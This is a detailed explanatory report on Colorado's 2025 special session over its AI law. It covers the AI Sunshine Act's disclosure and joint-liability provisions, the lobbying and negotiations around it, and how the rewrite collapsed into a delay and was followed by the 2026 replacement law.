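By the end of the first hearing, the sponsors had made several concessions from an earlier draft, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency*. They exempted certain anti-fraud tools at banks and developers of freely shared, modifiable software. They also excluded individual card and account transactions, which answered bankers' May complaint about declined card payments. Public bodies no longer had to provide the list of 20 characteristics or the correction procedure if people could get the information through an open-records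 request and the agency told them how.

### Who would pay for a violation

The Sunshine Act's most important addition concerned damages. Under Colorado's usual rule, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. The Act would have made the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system "facilitated", so the injured person could have collected the full amount from either.

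Suppose an employer's hiring software unlawfully screens out older applicants. A court sets one applicant's damages at $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Under the usual rule, the developer pays $30,000, and if the employer has no money, the applicant never gets the other $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $100,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $70,000 from the employer and bears the loss if it can't.

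Now suppose the violation happened because the employer fed applicants' birth dates into the software, a use the developer had specifically prohibited in its disclosures. The developer could escape joint liability only by also proving that this misuse caused the violation and that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. If the developer had not prohibited the use, it would instead have to prove that it neither intended nor could have foreseen the misuse. If the exception applied, the developer would owe at most $30,000 for its own share of the fault, or nothing if the court found the employer entirely to blame.

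Besides protecting people from bankrupt employers, the clause made developers liable even when they were not at fault. A developer whose product worked as intended could have owed the full damages because a customer broke the law with it, and would have carried that risk for every customer. An August 24 amendment would revise the clause.

The liability clause also made the lack of a private right of action matter less. An applicant could not have sued an employer for failing to send her a notice, but if she had a discrimination claim under another law, she could have sued a second and often richer defendant.

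### Why the groups accepted the trade

The coalition presented the bill on the Capitol steps on August 20, the day before the session. The ACLU of Colorado listed 20 participating organizations, compared with the 13 that had signed the December letter. The newcomers included Common Cause, several more unions and AARP Colorado, which represents older people.

The ACLU of Colorado said the bill offered "bare minimum protections" that would keep the core of the 2024 law while reducing the burden on businesses and public agencies. David Seligman, executive director of Towards Justice, said the bill was "not the final word" but an extremely important step. He argued that people have a right to know what factors a system relies on when it helps decide whether they get a job, an apartment or medical care. Pluribus News' *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law* described the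 plan as "a significant retrenchment".

The groups were bargaining under pressure because defending SB 24-205 unchanged risked a long delay or the passage of HB 25B-1008, which had bipartisan support. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote that Colorado must not let the 2024 law take effect in its current form, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025).

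Andrews (2025) reported in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, had expected civil-society groups to give up the right to appeal, a strict duty of care and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general. The Sunshine Act dropped all three. Stauss also thought the spring rewrite had failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a system after its release.

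The Sunshine Act favored deployers by relieving them of risk programs and impact assessments and exposing developers to greater liability. EPIC said that public-interest and labor groups had negotiated the bill with Colorado schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses, which mostly use AI systems rather than sell them. The ACLU of Colorado argued that shared liability would encourage developers to help their customers prevent bias. Titone said in MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) that developers have "the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does."

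The trade also followed from the coalition's earlier argument that people cannot challenge a system they do not know about. If the groups could keep only part of the law, notice was the part that made other legal claims possible. But they gave up the main provisions requiring deployers to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. The Sunshine Act would have relied much more on individuals to read their notices, suspect a violation and find a lawyer.

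### The hearing on August 21

Nobody testified in favor of SB 25-318 at its May hearing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses for the special-session bill, 14 who wanted amendments, three against and two neutral. Supporters included Forseth, Gedye, Robinson and Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice, as well as witnesses from AARP, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, the National Multiple Sclerosis Society and the communications workers' union. The turnout showed that the coalition had organized well and that its members could support this bill more readily than the spring compromise, but it did not measure public opinion.

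TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill outright. The Colorado Bankers Association was neutral.

Industry's most specific objection was that parts of the bill were probably not technologically feasible. In a letter to Rodriguez the day before, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) raised this objection to the list of 20 characteristics and to many of the access and correction requirements. It welcomed the end of impact assessments but asked for a delay until at least 2027.

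The objection to the list is weak for conventional scoring software. Federal law already requires credit-score disclosures to name up to four key factors that lowered a person's score, and producing a longer list takes much the same calculation. The objection is stronger for a language model that reads an entire résumé, because such a model does not work from a fixed set of traits, and methods for tracing its output to particular details give only approximate answers. The coalition had argued in December that a company unable to explain a decision should not automate it. The Sunshine Act would have had roughly that effect, since a deployer would have broken the law by using a system for which it could not produce the list.

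The association also warned of unsustainable costs for small businesses. A ten-person firm using a screening tool would have lost its partial exemption, but it would no longer have had a duty of care and could have had the developer send the notices. Its savings or added costs would have depended largely on how well the developer automated the work.

The Consumer Choice Center's *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules* (2025) complained that the bill reached beyond AI to most consumer technology. The bill did reach beyond AI, since it could cover a simple statistical formula, but it did not reach most consumer technology. Its main rules covered only software that contributed to decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, and they excluded calculators, spam filters, video games and other everyday tools. A separate rule applied outside such decisions, but it only required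 companies to tell people when they were interacting with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot.

Public agencies had a stronger case on cost. The Governor's Office of Information Technology and the state's economic development office asked for amendments. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that the bill as introduced would affect at least 19 state computer systems and cost at least $4.4 million in the current year and $7.1 million a year after that. Probation officers alone would have had to send disclosures to about 71,000 people a year. Staff assumed that a tenth of those people would challenge the results and that each challenge would take an average of 90 minutes.

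Polis wanted to reduce the cost of SB 24-205, which he had put at nearly $5 million a year, but the replacement might have cost the state more. The open-records exemption did not solve the problem. After the committee's amendments and new figures from departments, JBC Staff (2025), who advise the legislature's Joint Budget Committee, put the current year's appropriation at $4.8 million. The coalition's best reply was that the cost reflected how many people these systems were used to judge. Someone whose risk score affects her probation terms has at least as much reason to check the data as a rejected job applicant has. That argument was hard to make in a session called to close a budget gap.

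Two witnesses from CASE, the Colorado Association of School Executives, also asked for changes. Schools would have been deployers whenever software contributed to decisions about enrollment or educational opportunities. Legislative staff expected compliance costs for school districts but had no time to estimate them. The open-records exemption would have spared public schools the most detailed disclosures, but they would still have had to send the notice before each decision and the list of data types and sources afterward.

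The Senate committee approved the amended bill 4–3 on party lines, with Democrats in favor, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. Later that afternoon, a House committee advanced HB 25B-1008 by 8–5 (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2025), so each chamber now had its own plan for replacing the 2024 law.

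## How the August compromise failed and what followed the delay

The House dropped its own plan within a day. On August 22, its Appropriations Committee removed everything from HB 25B-1008 except a delay of SB 24-205 to October 2026, as Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*. The vote was 8–3, with support from both parties. Lindstedt said legislators needed a regular session to discuss the law properly. His co-sponsor Michael Carter, who sat on Aurora's school board, said the district had warned him that complying with the 2024 law would cost $1.5 million.

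Titone proposed a May 2026 start instead. She thought an October date would give the other side so much slack that they would "cut the rope and run away."

The committee's vote weakened the coalition's position. The AI Sunshine Act, SB 25B-004, was now the only bill left that would rewrite the law, and the bill's opponents no longer had to pass their own rewrite. If they stopped the Sunshine Act, the likely result was the delay they had wanted since May.

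### Sunday's deal

The Sunshine Act's supporters made further concessions on Sunday, August 24, according to the Colorado *Senate Journal* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee delayed the disclosure rules from February 1 to May 1, 2026. It also exempted the assessment tools that the state's probation officers already used, so people on probation would not have received disclosures about them. The committee's version appropriated about $2.7 million for the current year, less than the $4.8 million budget staff had estimated.

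On the Senate floor, Rodriguez then gave up the requirement that deployers automatically send people a list of the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a system's output. Deployers would instead have told people how to request a description of the most influential characteristics and their sources, and anyone who asked within 90 days would have received it. Deployers would still have had to notify people before the decision, including the name of the software and its developer, but an applicant who did not follow up would have learned little more than that.

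The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that by Sunday night, top Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of an agreement. The newspaper described the parties as consumer advocates, "some in the tech industry" and others, while Rodriguez listed them as consumer groups, labor, educators and business. Forseth wrote that the Colorado AFL-CIO had reached the compromise after working on it day and night.

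None of them named the companies that had agreed. Rodriguez may have meant the banks, hospitals and small businesses that had helped negotiate the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and TechNet, which were negotiating together on behalf of businesses, objected to the liability terms.

### What the liability amendment changed

Those terms concerned joint and several liability, which would have let an injured person collect full damages from either the developer or the deployer. TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that an amendment Rodriguez offered on Sunday would have created this liability and removed the bill's safe harbor for developers.

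The text published by the Colorado General Assembly shows that the bill had included joint liability since its introduction on August 21, so the amendment did not create it. The same text included the exception for developers that could prove misuse by a deployer.

The amendment deleted that exception but replaced it with three conditions. The developer would have shared liability only if the deployer used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, used it in a way the developer intended or reasonably anticipated, and did not materially alter the output with data reflecting its own judgment. All three had to hold, because the Senate's text joined them with "and". TSS Colorado's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* joined them with "or", which would have made any one of them enough.

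| | Bill as introduced | Sunday's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Developer shares liability unless it proves misuse | Developer shares liability only if three conditions hold |
| Developer's efforts to prevent misuse | Essential to the exception | Not mentioned |
| Use that the developer prohibited | Can excuse the developer | No automatic excuse |
| Recovering money from the other company | Not mentioned | Express right, with a jury or judge dividing the fault |

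The amendment would have helped developers in some cases and hurt them in others. If an employer used a tenant-screening score to choose among job applicants, and the developer could have foreseen this but had not prohibited it, the developer would have shared liability under the original clause. The amendment would have removed that liability because hiring was not the software's intended or advertised purpose.

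Suppose a developer of hiring software prohibited employers from rejecting applicants based on its score alone, but knew that some did so anyway. Under the original clause, the developer could have avoided joint liability by proving that it had done everything reasonable to stop them. Under the amendment, those efforts would not have protected it, because the employers were using hiring software to hire, in a way the developer anticipated.

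Both versions could make a developer pay for a customer's violation when the software worked as intended and nobody misused it. Rodriguez said a developer could still avoid shared liability by proving it had done nothing wrong, according to TSS Colorado, but his text did not provide for that. A developer that met the three conditions might have had to pay the injured person in full and then seek reimbursement from its customer, even if a jury found the customer entirely at fault.

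That night, Rodriguez asked the Senate to reverse the amendment so that he could keep negotiating, and senators agreed 35–0. Simon's *Colorado's AI Act* describes the reversal as a failed attempt to save the deal on Monday, but the Colorado Senate recorded it on Sunday. The original misuse exception was therefore back in the bill when the deal fell apart the next morning. Deleting the exception may have alarmed companies, but it cannot fully explain the collapse, because industry witnesses had already objected to joint liability on Thursday, when the exception was still in place.

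### Two accounts of the collapse

Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, telling the Senate on Monday that the other parties had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." Titone said technology companies had wanted unreasonable influence over the drafting and "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make."

Forseth wrote that Google, Amazon, Workday and the Colorado and US chambers of commerce "came out swinging" against the compromise. She accused the chambers of acting for Google but gave no evidence. The chambers had their own reasons to object, since joint liability could have made an employer pay for its software supplier's share of the fault.

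Business groups blamed the proposal itself. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber, argued that it would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system, raising legal risks for all businesses and discouraging AI development. Rodriguez also said that Colorado "could be the first state in the nation" to attach liability to AI systems that cause harm, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*. Being first might give companies a reason to go elsewhere, but it does not show that the rule was unfair, and SB 24-205 was also the first law of its kind.

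Industry leaders' better objection was that developers do not make hiring decisions and often cannot see enough of a customer's data to tell whether a decision was discriminatory. At Thursday's hearing, Rodriguez asked Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, who should be liable if a customer used a developer's system as intended, without modifying it, and it caused harm. "Someone should have liability," Price replied, but he did not think both companies should.

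Rodriguez worried about the opposite problem. A deployer may know little about the system it buys, yet the injured person would probably sue the deployer even if the developer's design had caused the bias. Developers are usually better placed to test a product before selling it, which supports holding them responsible for its faults but does not fully justify making them pay for a bankrupt customer's faults as well.

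Industry leaders also warned that shared liability would encourage employers to outsource discriminatory decisions to software vendors. This argument is weak, because an employer that did so would still have been liable for the full damages.

Vendors also faced some legal risk under existing law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling came early in the case, and the judge did not find that Workday had discriminated.

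Opposition to the clause extended beyond technology companies. Amy Bhikha, chief data officer in the Governor's Office of Information Technology, told the Senate committee that the clause could create "substantial legal liability" for the state if a vendor misused an AI system. Groups representing school boards and school executives later welcomed the delay, saying their members could not afford to comply by February.

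In both accounts, liability broke the deal. Defeating the Sunshine Act left industry with SB 24-205, including the duty of care, impact assessments and appeals that companies had called unworkable. Rodriguez complained that the technology industry had decided overnight that it "would rather return to SB24-205!" That choice makes sense if companies expected another chance to change the law before they had to obey it.

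### What the lobbying count measured

More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios analysis of state records that Simon quotes. Amazon, large health care companies and TechNet each hired several. Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, told colleagues that they had all witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage."

The 150 lobbyists represented every kind of client, including the coalition. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, mistakenly wrote that the technology industry had hired them all, enough to outnumber the state's 100 legislators. An early list of registrations in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) has 47 entries. Of these, 32 are for clients seeking amendments, ten for clients only monitoring the bill and five for supporters. The supporters included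 the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado AFL-CIO, while the clients seeking amendments included Microsoft, TechNet, United Airlines, mortgage lenders and the Colorado Municipal League. One lobbyist appears four times, for four different clients.

The count also does not show how much clients spent or whether they changed anyone's vote. A total above 100 is not unusual for a contested bill in Colorado. Axios (2026) found that more than 200 companies and organizations hired lobbyists to track one worker-safety bill the next spring, and nine other bills drew more than 100 organizations and lobbyists. But SB 25B-004 reached its total during a six-day session, and the early list suggests that clients who wanted changes far outnumbered those who supported the bill. The coalition was probably right that it faced a much larger lobbying effort, though the figure of 150 does not show how much larger.

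### How a rewrite became a delay

By Monday evening, Rodriguez saw no way to pass the rewrite. Legislators could not end the session until they had settled the AI question, so he replaced the entire text of SB 25B-004 with a provision delaying the 2024 law to June 30, 2026. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone," he told the Senate. Senators accepted the new text 34–0 and passed the bill 32–2.

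Titone took her name off the bill that night. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she said. She had proposed short delays herself, most recently on Friday, but had wanted this bill to give people new ways to challenge technology companies. Her co-sponsor, Representative Jennifer Bacon, remained a sponsor.

On Sunday the House gave preliminary approval to a longer delay, HB 25B-1008, which would have moved the law to October 1, and that bill was still awaiting a final vote on Tuesday, according to the Colorado House of Representatives' *House Calendar* (2025). The House instead passed SB 25B-004 that day by 48–14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The 48 included Bacon and the October bill's sponsors, Lindstedt and Carter, but not Titone.

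The House had amended the bill, so the Senate had to vote on it again. The amendment seems to have only removed a leftover reference to state spending from the title. Senators repassed the bill 29–3, and Polis signed it on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

The lopsided votes do not show how much support the 2024 law had, because senators who wanted to repeal it and senators who wanted to preserve it could both prefer a delay to the alternatives.

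The enacted bill kept its original title about increasing transparency for algorithmic systems but added no transparency requirements. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly replaced February 1 with June 30 throughout SB 24-205 and made a few wording changes. It kept every duty, the attorney general's enforcement power, and the presumption protecting companies that complied. It omitted everything the coalition had sought in the Sunshine Act, including shared liability for developers and a broader test for coverage.

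The delay was one day short of five months, but its timing mattered more than its length. The old date fell early in the 2026 regular session, so legislators would have had to hurry to change the law before it took effect. The new date fell about seven weeks after the session was due to end, which gave them the whole session to rewrite or repeal the law.

### Industry victory or law preserved

Business groups welcomed the delay. Furman thanked Rodriguez for giving companies more time instead of "pushing bad policy through a rushed special session process." Meghan Pensyl of the software association BSA called the delay constructive and said the deal that had circulated "fell short". Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said some businesses were pausing expansions or considering a move out of state until legislators eased the rules, but he did not name them.

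Some commentators saw the delay as a clear industry victory, as in the Axios headline *Big Tech wins in delay of Colorado's AI transparency bill* (2025). Oduro, policy manager at Data & Society, an institute that researches the social effects of technology, argued in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) that the industry had gained another session in which to weaken the law or have it repealed.

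Simon took the opposite view. He pointed out that the industry had not won a narrower scope, new exemptions or protection from liability, and that the law's supporters had already offered a delay of about three months. He thought the law had survived every serious challenge, and he expected sweeping changes to become "practically impossible" as the June deadline approached.

Simon described the text of the law correctly but gave too little weight to its start date. Until June 30, SB 24-205 did not require employers to tell applicants anything, and the attorney general could not enforce it. Simon's comparison with the three-month delay also omits that, in exchange, the Sunshine Act would have given people notices from May 1 and let them sue a second company. The enacted bill only delayed the law.

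The coalition's groups did not consider the law safe after it survived the session. Before the session, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology had urged legislators to reject "attempts to remove any meaningful oversight." Afterward, Forseth predicted "more fighting" in 2026. She accused Polis of having wanted to weaken or repeal worker and consumer protections in a session he had called to deal with the budget.

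### The replacement of 2026

Polis then convened a working group of technology groups and consumer advocates, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Its work led to SB 26-189, introduced in May 2026, which repealed the 2024 law and adopted many of the group's recommendations. Rodriguez, who had written the 2024 law, was the main sponsor of its replacement. He said the bill struck "an appropriate balance" by protecting consumers without placing onerous demands on developers or the businesses that use AI.

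The legislature passed the replacement bill before June 30, so SB 24-205 never took effect. The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general is due to write rules before then. Elon Musk's company xAI also took the dispute to court, and the US Justice Department intervened in the case.

Business groups entered the 2026 session asking legislators only to do no harm, and they counted the AI rewrite among their major wins, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). Consumer advocates had taken part in the working group, so the replacement was not simply industry's bill. But the repeal came only weeks before the law would have taken effect, and Simon had expected large changes to be out of reach by then. Oduro had foreseen how opponents would use another session, and Titone had warned the House in May 2025 that companies given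 more time would try to repeal the law.
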